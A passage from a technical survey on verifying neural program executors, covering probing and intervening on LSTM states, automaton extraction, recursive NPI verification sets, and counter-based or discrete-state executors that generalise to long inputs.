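A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from the state. To test an executor, the researcher records $h$ at every step of many runs and labels each state with the number of steps taken so far or the final answer. The researcher then trains the probe on some runs and tests it on others. The early decoding of sorted lists in the insertion-sort model was a similar test, though it reused the model's own decoder.

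Under rule B, the state must contain a count, at least up to the limit, and a good enough probe will find it. A probe may also find a count under rule A, because any part of the state that changes regularly reveals the step number even if it never affects an output. Finding a count therefore doesn't distinguish the two rules. Not finding one is slightly better evidence for rule A, but the state may still contain a count in a form that a small classifier cannot read.

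Another weakness of probing for the final answer is that a half-sorted array may already reveal much of it. A second probe that receives only the observations shows how much of the first probe's accuracy comes from what is visible.

Readable counts are to be expected in an LSTM because its cell can easily work as a counter. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show how this follows from the update

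$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$

where $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates between 0 and 1, and the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, the cell adds or subtracts one at each step. With $f_t$ at 1 and $i_t$ at 0 it holds its value, and with both at 0 it returns to zero. All of these settings lie at the ends of the gates' ranges, where training can reach them and keep them fairly easily. A GRU mixes its old value with a new one and never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so it cannot count indefinitely in this way.

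Weiss and colleagues trained networks of ten units to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, and strings with equal runs of a's, b's and c's.

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| a's and b's, trained up to $n = 100$ | Correct up to $n = 256$ | Accepts one b too many beyond $n = 38$ |
| a's, b's and c's, trained up to $n = 50$ | Correct up to $n = 100$ | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
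| Accuracy on 1,000 random strings per task | 100% and 98.6% | 87.0% and 86.9% |

Their plots of the LSTM's cell on 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's show it clearly counting up and then down, although the network misclassified that string. They attribute the error to gates that had not quite reached their limits, so that the cell might rise by 0.99 for each a but fall by only 0.98 for each b. At that rate, the count would be off by 1 after 100 pairs. This network had learned to count, but its count drifted, so counting and drift are not always competing explanations.

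The experiment shows that an LSTM core can readily learn to count steps when the task requires it. BUBBLE does not require a step count if the ends of the array are visible, so the result makes a hidden count in an NPI plausible but is not evidence that one exists. The result also shows why tests should include the cell, since an LSTM normally passes the cell through a squashing function before it reaches the hidden vector, and large counts that differ in the cell can be almost equal afterwards.

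### Information that is present but unused

The usual objection to probes is that a network may contain information it does not use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a set of changes to the state that would have no effect, which they call the behavioural null-space. For a computation $\psi$ and a set of states $X$, it is

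$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\}$$

If a step count varies only along directions in this set, a probe can read it but no output depends on it. For an executor, $\psi$ has to cover the rest of the call, because a count that has not yet reached its limit will seem unused if $\psi$ covers only the next step.

Units can track a value closely without being enough to control it, as one of the counting LSTMs in the earlier transplant experiments shows. It had 20 units, and two of them followed the count so closely that a probe would have read it from them easily. When Grant and colleagues swapped the values of those two units between runs, the count transferred in only 39.9% of trials, and the failures followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping the network's state along a single learned direction, which drew on many units, transferred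 the count in 82.6% of trials, so the network did use its count.

A probe can still suggest where to intervene. If changing the state along the probe's direction alters when a call returns, the network uses something in that direction. If the change has no effect, even near lengths at which the network fails, the count is probably a by-product.

### Extracting an automaton

Extraction tries to recover the whole set of behavioural states instead of testing for one suspected quantity. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for networks that accept or reject strings. It uses L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from answers to queries about whether a given string is accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct.

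The researcher answers the first kind by running the network on the string. For the second, the method divides the network's possible state vectors into regions and treats each region as one state, which produces a second, rough automaton. The method explores both automata together, and where they disagree on a string, it runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton. If the regions were too coarse, the method splits one of them and restarts the comparison.

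Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages. On random languages whose smallest automata had 10 states, the extracted automata nearly always had 10 or 11 states and agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings at every tested length, up to 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides every dimension of the state into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

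The method also found faults that ordinary tests had missed. One network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings as having balanced or unbalanced brackets, but extraction found an unbalanced string that it accepted. Another recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, yet accepted "25.net". Random sampling found neither error in the time allowed.

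To use this on BUBBLE, a tester would treat a sequence of observations as the string and check whether the network returns after it. A complete extraction should then find either behaviour that matches the one-state rule A or the extra states that rule B needs to keep its count. The method adds a state only when some real input to the network requires it, so an extra state would prove a difference in behaviour.

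Failing to find one would prove much less, because the method starts with coarse regions and can accept an automaton that is too small. It once did this with an LSTM, stopping at two states. In the bracket experiment, each counterexample extended the automaton by only one level of nesting. A limit of fifty calls could go undetected if the search never reached a sequence long enough to trigger it.

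On complicated networks, extraction can run out of time before it finds an accurate automaton. After 178 seconds on the email network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the extraction then timed out. L* also has to try every symbol from every state, so a larger alphabet means more queries. The largest alphabet in these experiments had 38 symbols, while the original sorting environment of Cai and colleagues has up to 242 possible observations.

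Weiss and colleagues state that agreement between their two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network. A fast method that provides such a guarantee for every network is unlikely to exist. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that even approximating one measure of the distance between a probabilistic automaton and a finite-precision recurrent network is NP-hard, and states that the argument extends easily to LSTMs and GRUs. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

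### States the network would not reach by itself

An intervention can also mislead by creating a state that never occurs when the network runs normally. The network's response may then come from a part of the computation that is otherwise inactive.

Grant and colleagues, in their work on divergent representations, show how easily an intervention can move a state outside its natural distribution. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point produces a state at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, which is outside the disc. The same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common intervention methods on trained networks, and all three moved the states away from their natural distribution.

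Moving the state outside its natural range is harmless if the change lies in the behavioural null-space, meaning directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, but it can also create a false effect. In a small hand-built network, adding the average difference between two classes to the state changed the decision as intended, but partly through a unit that was silent for every natural input. Moving the altered state back into the natural range restored the original decision.

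A tester can check how far an altered state $a$ lies from the natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score text, fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to natural states and computes

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}$$

By default, the library flags any state with $D$ above 2. That threshold would be too low for the NPI's 1,024 numbers, because a typical draw from a normal distribution with that many dimensions has a $D$ of about 32. A better threshold would come from natural states left out of the fit. The library also labels a flagged change as probably spurious when the change has a large effect, but a genuine dependence on a step count would have a large effect too.

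Another safeguard is to train the intervention to produce more natural states. Grant and colleagues added a term that pulls each altered state towards the average of natural states with the same intended values. On synthetic data, this reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still succeeded more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out false effects. An altered state can also seem harmless in one context but change the output in another, so a tester should repeat each intervention at several observations.

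The objection is much weaker for a whole-state transplant in bubble sort. The inserted state comes from a real run, and if the observations match, the core continues the sweep as it would have on the joined array. The objection still applies to a reset, because ordinary sorting never starts BUBBLE with a zero state in the middle of an array. If the results of a matched transplant and a reset conflict, the transplant is the better evidence.

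## Recursion, state resets and proofs from finite tests

Resets and transplants help a tester find out what a recurrent state does during a long call. Cai and colleagues made this less important by keeping every call short. Without changing the network, they rewrote the training traces so that each loop became a program that calls itself. The interpreter starts every call with $h$ at zero, so a network that imitates these traces never carries a state for more than a few steps, however long the input is. A tester can then run every input sequence that a call can receive, and if the network handles all of them correctly, it is correct on inputs of any size.

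### Two traces for addition

Cai and colleagues print a non-recursive and a recursive trace side by side for an addition problem whose first column produces a carry. The first twelve lines of the two traces are identical.

| Lines | Non-recursive trace | Recursive trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADD starts | The same |
| 2–7 | ADD1 writes 1 in the output row and calls CARRY, which takes three actions | The same |
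| 8–12 | LSHIFT moves the four pointers to the next column | The same |
| 13 | ADD calls ADD1 | ADD calls ADD |

At line 13, the scratch pad is the same in both versions. In the non-recursive trace, the core chooses ADD1 with a state it has already updated for the first column. By the thousandth column, it has updated that state about 2,000 times. In the recursive trace, the core calls ADD again and chooses ADD1 as the first step of the new call, with $h$ at zero and the pointers on the new column. Its only information about the earlier columns is the carry, which is on the pad.

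Each call to ADD now takes at most three steps (ADD1, LSHIFT and ADD). The weights could still contain a fault like that of the invented rule B, which stopped a sweep after six calls, but no call would last long enough to trigger it. A fault that stopped a call after two steps would show up as an error on the first problem with two columns.

The interpreter saves the caller's state at each of these nested calls, so adding 3,000-digit numbers could leave 3,000 saved states on the stack. In the pseudocode, however, the core computes the return probability at the same step as the next call. ADD's call to itself can therefore be its last step, in which case nothing uses its saved state afterwards. Cai and colleagues note that an interpreter can use this to keep the stack from growing too deep.

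### Three loops in bubble sort

Addition needs one recursive call because ADD contains the only loop. Bubble sort has three loops, one each in BUBBLESORT, BUBBLE and RESET. The table gives the largest number of steps in one call for an array of $n$ elements.

| Program | No recursion | One recursive call | Three recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUBBLESORT | $2n$ | 3 | 3 |
| BUBBLE | $n$ | $n$ | 2 |
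| BSTEP | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| RESET | $n$ | $n$ | 2 |
| LSHIFT | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The partially recursive version has one recursive call, in BUBBLESORT, so BUBBLE and RESET still run longer on longer arrays. The fully recursive version moves their loops into BSTEP and LSHIFT. BSTEP compares a pair, moves the pointers right and calls itself. The last call finds the pointer beyond the end of the array and returns immediately. LSHIFT works the same way in the other direction.

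A single remaining loop is enough to prevent a proof by finite testing, because the calls that contain it can be arbitrarily long.

### The verification theorem

Cai and colleagues state what a tester has to prove as

$$\forall i \in V, \quad M(i) \Downarrow P(i)$$

Here $i$ is a sequence of step inputs within one call, each consisting of an observation, the current program and its arguments. $V$ is the set of all such sequences that can occur when the correct program runs on valid problems. $M(i)$ is the network's output after it has processed the sequence, and $P(i)$ is the correct program's next step. The arrow means "evaluates to". In words, the network outputs the same step as the correct program for every sequence in $V$.

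The recurrent state $h$ starts at zero and the core updates it only from the step inputs, so the sequence $i$ determines its value at every step. The formula can therefore leave $h$ out. Two calls with the same sequence have the same $h$ and the same output, so the tester does not need to know what $h$ contains.

The theorem concerns single calls, but induction extends it to whole runs. If the network has so far emitted the same steps as the correct program on a valid problem, its scratch pad and calls in progress also match the program's. The step inputs that the current call has received therefore form a sequence in $V$, and by the theorem the network's next step is correct. Every step is thus correct, so the network finishes with the correct result whenever the program finishes.

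The proof is practical only if $V$ is finite. If no call takes more than $k$ steps and each step input has at most $m$ possible values, then $V$ contains at most

$$m + m^2 + \cdots + m^k$$

sequences. The general bound for finite-state machines required test sequences about as long as the number of states, which ruled out a practical test for an LSTM. Recursion limits the length of the sequences directly, so the number of states the LSTM could use no longer matters.

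### Building the set of valid sequences

The tester must include in $V$ every sequence that a valid problem can produce, and no others. If $V$ omits one, the network may later receive a sequence that nobody tested. The correct program may not define a next step for the extra sequences in an overly large $V$, so a good network could fail the test on inputs that never arise in use.

Cai and colleagues derive $V$ from the reference program. For every subprogram, they work out which observations are possible when a call starts and which can follow when it ends. They start from the main program's possible initial observations and follow its steps. If a step is an elementary action, they reason about what the executor could observe next, and if it is a subprogram, they use the outcomes found for it so far. A recursive program's outcomes depend on themselves, so they repeat the procedure until the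 outcomes stop changing. Running the program on the resulting observations gives $V$.

One example is NEXT_START, a program in their topological sort that looks for the next unexplored vertex. A vertex is white if it is new and black if the program has finished with it. If the current vertex is black, NEXT_START moves to the next one and calls itself. If the vertex is white or there are none left, it returns. A call that starts on a white vertex or past the last one leaves the pointer where it is, so the outcome is known. A call that starts on a black vertex makes one move, after which the observation is white, black or past the end. The nested call can then finish only on a white vertex or past the end, and repeating the procedure adds nothing new.

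A call to NEXT_START therefore has only five possible complete sequences of colours, whatever the size of the graph. Two have a single observation, either white or past the end. The other three start with black, followed by white, black or past the end. In the non-recursive version, one call could pass any number of black vertices in a row, and each number would give a different sequence.

A tester can also run the reference program on many problems and record the sequences that occur. This avoids much of the reasoning, but the sample may not include rare cases. Cai and colleagues say the tester must still check every possible pair of consecutive observations, especially before and after an elementary action.

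They suggest that a computer could generate $V$ from a precise definition of the program, and a later paper, *Learning What to Learn in a Neural Program*, describes a method for building verification sets automatically. Repeating the updates until nothing changes is easy to automate. Determining what a pointer move might bring into view is harder, because it depends on what the rest of the environment can contain.

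### Adding two columns

Once the tester has $V$, they must find problems that together produce every sequence in $V$ when the reference program runs on them. These problems form the verification set, $S_V$. For addition, Cai and colleagues constructed $S_V$ by hand, using the fact that each call to ADD involves only two adjacent columns.

The sum 4,231 + 5,326 has no carries. The first call to ADD adds 1 and 6, then moves to the column with 3 and 2. The network receives the same inputs at each step of the first call in 31 + 26. The second call matches the first call in 23 + 32, and the third matches the first call in 42 + 53. The rest of the long sum matches the rest of 42 + 53. A network that handles these three short problems correctly must also handle the four-digit one correctly. The same argument applies to a sum of any length without carries, as long as the tests cover every pair of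 adjacent columns in it.

The tests must cover pairs of adjacent columns as well as single columns, because some programs run with pointers in two columns at once. LSHIFT moves the four pointers one at a time. In 31 + 26, the pointers on the two numbers start at 1 and 6, then move to 3 and 6, then to 3 and 2. CARRY also moves one pointer into the next column while the others stay where they are.

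The tester can give a column an incoming carry by putting 1 + 9 to its right. For instance, 241 + 759 tests how the network adds 4 and 5 with a carry of 1 and then moves on to 2 and 7.

The verification set for addition has 20,181 problems. It assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and that neither starts with a zero, unless it is the single digit 0. Cai and colleagues do not break the total down, but a simple count reproduces it:

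$$100 \times 2 \times 100 + 100 + 81 = 20{,}181$$

The right-hand column can contain any of 100 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, and the left-hand column can also contain any of 100 pairs, which makes 20,000 cases. In the remaining cases, the left-hand column is empty, so the right-hand one is the last in the sum. Without an incoming carry, it can contain any of 100 pairs. With a carry, the numbers have at least two digits and neither can start with zero, which leaves 81 pairs.

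Each problem in a set built this way needs at most four digits. Two are for the columns under test, and there may also be one on the right to force a carry and one on the left to avoid a leading zero. Passing these short tests is enough to prove that the network correctly adds numbers with 5,000 digits, or any other length, if the numbers satisfy the two assumptions.

### The four verification sets

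For the other tasks, Cai and colleagues generated random problems until the set covered every sequence in $V$.

| Task | Training traces | Verification set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with up to 3 digits | 20,181 problems |
| Bubble sort variant | 3, from arrays of 6 and 7 elements | One array of 10 elements |
| Topological sort | 6, from graphs of 5 and 7 vertices | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, from arrays of 5 elements | One array of 10 elements |

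The trained recursive networks reproduced the reference traces on all of these problems. For addition, the verification set is about 100 times as large as the training set, so the network must have correctly handled many column pairs absent from its training traces. Nothing guaranteed this in advance. Recursion allows a finite test to find a wrong decision, but it does not prevent a network from learning one, as AlphaNPI's errors on long lists suggest.

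A test on one array of ten elements can prove something about how the recursive program handles arrays of a million. The program makes about 90 comparisons while sorting the ten elements, each in a separate call to BSTEP, and these calls fall into a few types that recur in every larger array. In the non-recursive program, the length of each loop would depend on the size of the array, so success on ten elements would be evidence of little beyond success on other arrays of ten.

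The size of a verification set is also a poor guide to a task's difficulty. One sorted array produces many sequences, while each addition problem in the count above contributes one new combination. Cai and colleagues also did not look for the smallest possible set.

### Why the bubble sort encoder changed

The proof for bubble sort applies to the variant in which the network receives yes-or-no answers instead of digits. Cai and colleagues did not verify the original recursive network, which received the digits. The digits made $V$ unnecessarily large and the verification set much harder to construct.

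A single call to BSTEP compares two digits and then moves on, which brings a third digit or the end of the array into view. There are 1,000 combinations of three digits and 100 of two digits followed by the end, or 1,100 in all. In the variant, the network's input shows only whether the left value is less than or equal to the right one. The answer is yes or no before the move, and after it there is a yes, a no or the end of the array, which makes six combinations.

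The change also lets the network sort any values that the environment can compare, not only single digits. The environment now compares the values instead of the network, and the proof assumes that these comparisons are correct.

Quicksort needed a similar adjustment. An earlier version had no elementary action for moving one pointer directly to another's position, so it required more subprograms and more observations. It generalised just as well in tests, but the extra complexity made it hard to work out the cases needed to verify it, so Cai and colleagues changed the algorithm.

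Quicksort also shows that the method isn't limited to tail recursion. After a nested call sorts one side of the pivot, the outer call to QUICKSORT has to resume and sort the other side. The interpreter restores the outer call's saved state, which the nested call cannot change. That state may stay saved for thousands of steps, but the core updates it only about ten times before the outer call ends.

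### What the proof establishes

If $V$ is complete and the environment behaves as the tester assumed, the proof shows that the network gives the correct result on every valid problem. This is a much stronger conclusion than a perfect score on random tests would support. The non-recursive addition network also added correctly at every length up to 5,000 digits, but those tests don't show whether it would add correctly at 6,000.

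The proof does not show how the network chooses its steps. Within a call, $h$ may contain a step count, a place in a memorised sequence or something else. The proof holds in any of these cases if the outputs are right on every sequence in $V$. Cai and colleagues write that the recursive networks have learned the true semantics of their programs. The proof justifies this claim if it means that the networks behave like the programs on all valid inputs, but not if it means that they compute each step in the intended way.

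Cai and colleagues also say that such a proof is impossible without recursion, which is true for their method because it only runs the network on problems. Someone who examined $h$ might be able to prove that a non-recursive ADD returns to one of a few known states after every column, and then test it from each of those states. With recursion, there is no need to examine $h$ because the interpreter guarantees that it returns to zero.

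In practice, the proof holds only if the network in use computes the same outputs as the one the tester checked. Hardware that rounds numbers differently could push a return probability across the 0.5 threshold if it was already very close. A tester can reduce this risk by checking that no output in the verification runs was close to a tie.

### Where the method stops working

The proof fails if $V$ is incomplete, and an assumption about valid inputs can make $V$ incomplete for a particular user. For example, the verification set of 20,181 problems does not cover 96 + 125 because the two numbers have different lengths, and writing the sum as 096 + 125 breaks the rule against leading zeros. The network may well add these numbers correctly, but this proof does not guarantee it. Cai and colleagues say that a tester can remove both assumptions, and that allowing leading zeros would make the set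 only slightly larger.

The method also requires a reference program to build $V$ and supply the correct steps. Anyone who has such a program could run it instead of the neural executor. A neural executor is more useful for inputs that ordinary programs handle badly, such as handwriting or speech, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is inadequate for these. A 28 by 28 pixel image with 256 shades of grey has $256^{784}$ possible values, or roughly $10^{1888}$. No tester could cover them all, and most of the images would not show a digit.

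One could verify the executor on correctly recognised digits and measure the recogniser's accuracy separately, but the guarantee would hold only when the recogniser makes no mistakes. Two 1,000-digit numbers contain 2,000 digits, so a recogniser with 99.9% accuracy per digit and independent errors would read all of them correctly only about 13.5% of the time.

*Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples* (2017) describes neural programs that learn to parse without reference traces. They operate a machine with its own call stack and instructions for calling and returning. The network bases each decision only on the top of the stack, and it learned through a search based on reinforcement learning. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and all test sets. Recursion can therefore help without recursive traces, but perfect test scores do not prove the program correct,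 and a verification set would still require an independent account of the correct steps.

### Keeping the proof when the network learns more

A proof applies to one set of weights. Xiao and colleagues point out that a recursive NPI may no longer be correct on old tasks if learning a new one changes its core. Freezing the core does not fully solve the problem, because new keys in the program memory can still disrupt old programs. The tester would have to rerun the old verification sets after every addition.

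Xiao and colleagues designed a version of the NPI that avoids this. Its core executes only a few general templates, which they call combinators. The four main combinators run steps in sequence, choose between two branches, repeat a step along a list, and divide a problem into parts. A specific program, such as one sweep of bubble sort, fills in a template's blanks with the subprograms to call and the condition to check. The core chooses only among the subprograms in those blanks, so new programs elsewhere in memory cannot interfere.

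A separate network, the detector, turns the observation into a yes-or-no answer, and the core receives only that answer. The recurrent state starts from the current template's vector rather than from zero. This works equally well for a proof because the starting state is still fixed and known.

A tester can verify the core and its templates once, freeze them, and then verify only the new detectors for each new task. Xiao and colleagues report that bubble sort needs 123 test inputs for four detectors, compared with 2,078 for the six subprograms of a recursive NPI. The 2,078 figure is hard to compare with the single array that Cai and colleagues used, because one array supplies many inputs to the subprograms and the two papers may not have used the same encoder.

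The guarantee requires leaving less for the network to learn. In supervised training, Xiao and colleagues write the specific programs directly into memory from their traces instead of training them. The proof shows that the network executes these programs correctly, but whoever supplies them must still ensure that they sort.

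## Replacing the recurrent state with counters and discrete states

Recursion shortens how long a recurrent state lasts but doesn't limit what it contains. Several groups have limited the contents instead, so that each step passes on a few readable values rather than a thousand numbers whose meaning is unknown. These designs range from the least restrictive, which keeps a step counter that can grow without limit, to the most restrictive, which allows only a handful of states.

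### A counter for each procedure

Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, replaced the recurrent state with a program counter, which records how many steps the current procedure has taken. The executor's whole memory is a stack with one entry for each call in progress:

$$m_t = [(g_1, \tau_1), \ldots, (g_n, \tau_n)]$$

Here $g$ is the name of a procedure and $\tau$ is its counter. Each procedure has two small feedforward networks that take the current observation and the counter as input. One selects the next action or the next procedure to call, and the other determines whether to return.

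The counter is enough for CARRY. Its first two steps have identical observations, but the counter is 0 at the first and 1 at the second, so the procedure can move left and then write.

Other tasks need a longer count. In NanoCraft, an agent on a 6-by-6 grid constructs a rectangular building at a given location. A number in the observation determines how many times one procedure must move right to get there, and the procedure can tell when to stop by comparing that number with its counter. After training on 64 demonstrations with the calls marked, the model completed every test episode, while an NPI completed 72.4%.

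### Training on partly annotated traces

Someone has to mark where each call begins and ends in an NPI's training traces. Fox and colleagues wanted to use traces that list only the elementary actions, so training had to work out the calls. Write $\xi$ for the visible observations and actions and $\zeta$ for the unknown sequence of stack contents. The gradient for an unmarked trace is then an average over all the call sequences that could have produced it, weighted by their probability:

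$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\xi \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\zeta \mid \xi, \theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log P(\zeta, \xi \mid \theta)\right]$$

The number of possible call sequences grows exponentially with the length of the trace. But with a main program and one level of procedures below it, the only unknowns at each step are a procedure and a counter value. Five procedures allow at most 500 combinations at the hundredth action, so a standard dynamic-programming method can compute the average exactly. An LSTM's state has too many possible values to list in this way. For deeper hierarchies, Fox and colleagues trained the lowest level first and worked upwards, using a temporary LSTM in place of the levels they had not yet trained.

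The method was tested on addition, using 160 traces of problems with 1 to 10 digits. The scores for the other two models come from earlier work on Neural Program Lattices, a method for training NPIs on partly annotated traces.

| Model | Traces with calls marked | 500 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPI | 160 | Below 100% | Below 100% |
| Neural Program Lattices | 10 | 100% | Below 100% |
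| Hierarchical procedures | 3 | 100% | 100% |

The NPI architecture can do better than it did here, since the non-recursive NPI of Cai and colleagues added 5,000-digit numbers after training on 200 traces. The result with three marked traces also depended on evaluating snapshots from different points in training. Fox and colleagues did this because, with fewer than ten marked traces, the top-level procedure became wrong if training went on too long.

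### A visible counter can still mislead

A procedure with a counter can still follow the invented rule B and end a sweep early by returning when $\tau$ reaches six. Fox and colleagues warn that the network that decides when to return may learn a "spurious dependency" on the counter and generalise poorly to counts not seen in training. They therefore made the counter optional for this decision and searched, level by level, for whether to include it. A step count can't be removed from an LSTM this way, because nobody knows which of the LSTM's numbers hold the count.

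A tester can also look for the fault directly. The two networks' outputs depend only on the observation and the counter, so the order of earlier observations no longer matters. The four visible cells have 11 possible values each, so there are 14,641 possible observations. To check every call of up to 1,000 steps, a tester would run each procedure on about 14.6 million combinations of observation and counter value. Checking an NPI would require testing every possible sequence of observations. If the return decision ignores the counter, 14,641 checks are enough to test that decision for calls of any length.

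A proof for all lengths looks possible even with the counter included. The networks use ReLU units, so for a fixed observation each output score is a piecewise linear function of the counter, with finitely many pieces. Beyond the last bend, every score is linear, so any two distinct scores cross at most once. Ignoring rounding error, a tester could therefore calculate every count at which the decision changes. Fox and colleagues reported accuracy and did not attempt such a proof.

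### Procedures that nobody named

In a follow-up, *Hierarchical Variational Imitation Learning of Control Programs*, Fox, Shin and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of model on traces with no calls marked. A second set of networks took each whole trace as input and estimated which procedures could have produced it. These estimates guided the training of the procedures themselves, which received only the current observation and their counters.

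On bubble sort with lists of up to 10 integers, the model reproduced 76% of test traces exactly after 30 demonstrations, while a four-layer LSTM needed more than 70 demonstrations to do as well. The researchers also trained both kinds of model on short runs of small robot-control programs and tested them on longer runs. The procedures generalised better than the LSTM on all but one of these programs.

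The state is now small enough to list in full, but a reader still has to work out what it means. The stack may show that procedure 4 is at its third step, for example, but not what procedure 4 does. The model developed the procedures during training, and each one could in principle have performed the entire task.

### A core that receives one yes or no

The combinatory NPI of Xiao and colleagues keeps an LSTM core, but the core runs only templates and receives only a detector's yes or no, so its hidden state needs to carry very little information. The template for linear recursion has one condition and three blanks for programs. If the detector's answer is yes, the core calls the first program, then the second, then the template itself. If the answer is no, it calls the third. For one sweep of bubble sort, the three programs are "compare and swap", "move both pointers right" and "do nothing",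 and the condition is that the right-hand pointer is still inside the array.

The core still needs a recurrent state. Suppose the template for a two-way choice tests whether the left value is larger than the right one. If it is, the core calls a swap. The left value is then the smaller one, so the test result changes from true to false in the middle of the call. The core therefore has to store which branch it is on and how far along it is.

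Xiao and colleagues trained LSTMs on all 57 templates that branch only at the start and recurse only at the end. An LSTM with five units learned every template perfectly, compared with the 512 units in the original NPI's core.

The small input also makes the core easy to check. The longest of the four main templates makes five calls, so its core can receive at most 32 sequences of yes-or-no answers. A tester can run them all without knowing what the questions are about. The detectors need their own tests, but each is an ordinary classifier that gives one answer about one observation.

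### Graph executors with a finite list of states

Graph executors need a different restriction because they carry a vector for every node. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) limits each node and edge to one state from a fixed list. At every step, the network computes a new vector for each node, scores the possible states, keeps only the highest-scoring state and discards the vector. Choosing a single state gives no useful gradient, so during training the network makes a softened choice that gradually sharpens.

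They also made each node take only the message from the neighbour with the highest attention score. Ordinary attention averages the messages from all neighbours, which can produce unfamiliar values on larger graphs. With a single sender that has only finitely many states, only finitely many messages are possible.

Edge weights and path lengths do not fit into a short list of states, so the network keeps such numbers in a separate flow. The number $s_i$ at node $i$ changes according to

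$$s_i^{t+1} = \text{inc}(x_i^t) + \text{keep}(x_i^t)\, s_i^t + \sum_{j} \text{push}(e_{ji}^t)\, s_{ji}^t$$

where $x_i$ is the node's state, $e_{ji}$ is the state of the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $s_{ji}$ is that edge's number. The functions inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1 and depend only on the states. A similar rule updates the numbers on edges. In Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, for example, the network can add a node's distance to the weight of an outgoing edge and then copy the sum to the node at the other end. It never has to learn to add, only when to.

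Numbers can influence states only by determining which edge the network marks. Among the edges leading to a node, it marks the one with the smallest or largest number, and the mark raises that edge's attention score. The smallest path length therefore has the same effect whether it is 7 or 7,000.

### Results with hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes. The tasks were breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm, finding a maximal set of unconnected nodes, and eccentricity, the greatest distance from a given node to any other. On test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, the network made no errors on any task in any of five training runs. A single network trained on all six tasks also scored 100%.

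Accuracy on single nodes can hide how much better the new network is than an ordinary executor. In breadth-first search on graphs of 1,600 nodes, the stronger of two baselines got 98.5% of nodes right but never got every node in a graph right. Without the restriction to discrete states, the new network did no better than the baselines, even though it still kept the numbers separate.

### Checking correctness by cases

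A node's next state depends only on its current state and the message it receives. Breadth-first search needs only two node states, so there are four combinations of a node's own state and the sender's. A tester can run all the combinations for nodes and edges and compare each result with the algorithm's. Unlike a verification set for a recursive NPI, this test doesn't need sequences, because the input already contains everything from earlier steps that affects the result.

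The mark for the best number is only one input to the attention score, so the tester has to check separately that it raises the score for every pair of states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained models by hand in this way and concluded that the models follow the algorithms on graphs of any size. Their conclusion does not cover when the network stops, because the length of the reference run determines the number of steps.

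### A count that appeared without hints

The same design failed when they removed the hints on breadth-first search, the only task they tried without them. They varied the number of states, the graph sizes and the training schedule, but no model reached a perfect validation score.

The discrete states made it possible to see what the best models had learned. A model with $k$ node states mostly used them to number the layers around the start node. It found most of the correct parents within the first $k$ layers but failed beyond them. A model with enough states might have been perfect on every validation graph and still have failed on deeper graphs.

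This is much like rule B, except that the limit is easy to see. The experiment also shows that a network with discrete states can still learn a rule that depends on size, because it can use any spare states to count. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova recommend using as few states as possible. They argue that with few enough states, a perfect score on varied enough validation graphs would imply correctness on all graphs.

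### Finding the states after training

More recent work leaves the state free during training and looks for discrete states afterwards. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small controllers that move over an unbounded grid, reading and writing one cell at a time. The traces listed what the reference program read, wrote and did next, with no calls and no internal states. The controller's state changes by one matrix multiplication per step,

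$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}$$

where $x_t$ is the symbol it reads and $A$ holds one learned matrix for each symbol.

After training on 25 traces of binary sums with at most three digits, a controller added 5,000-digit numbers correctly. Because it sees one cell at a time and must move back and forth between the numbers, adding two such numbers made up entirely of ones takes about 50 million steps, and the state is never reset. Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs passed the same tests, which is some of the strongest evidence that an unconstrained state can remain reliable far beyond its training length.

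The traces did not guarantee this result. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty addition controller that matches the reference program on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct program. They also trained controllers with 22 or 33 dimensions, which were large enough to represent the faulty rule, and five of the six configurations still passed at 5,000 digits. Training evidently favoured the rule that generalises, but the researchers leave open why and how reliably.

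One method of extracting a discrete program records hidden states during many runs and groups those that lie close together. If a group leads to conflicting next steps, the method repeats the grouping with a smaller distance threshold. A second method works for a variant whose matrices contain probabilities. It uses further training to push each column towards a single certain outcome, then selects the most likely outcome in each column.

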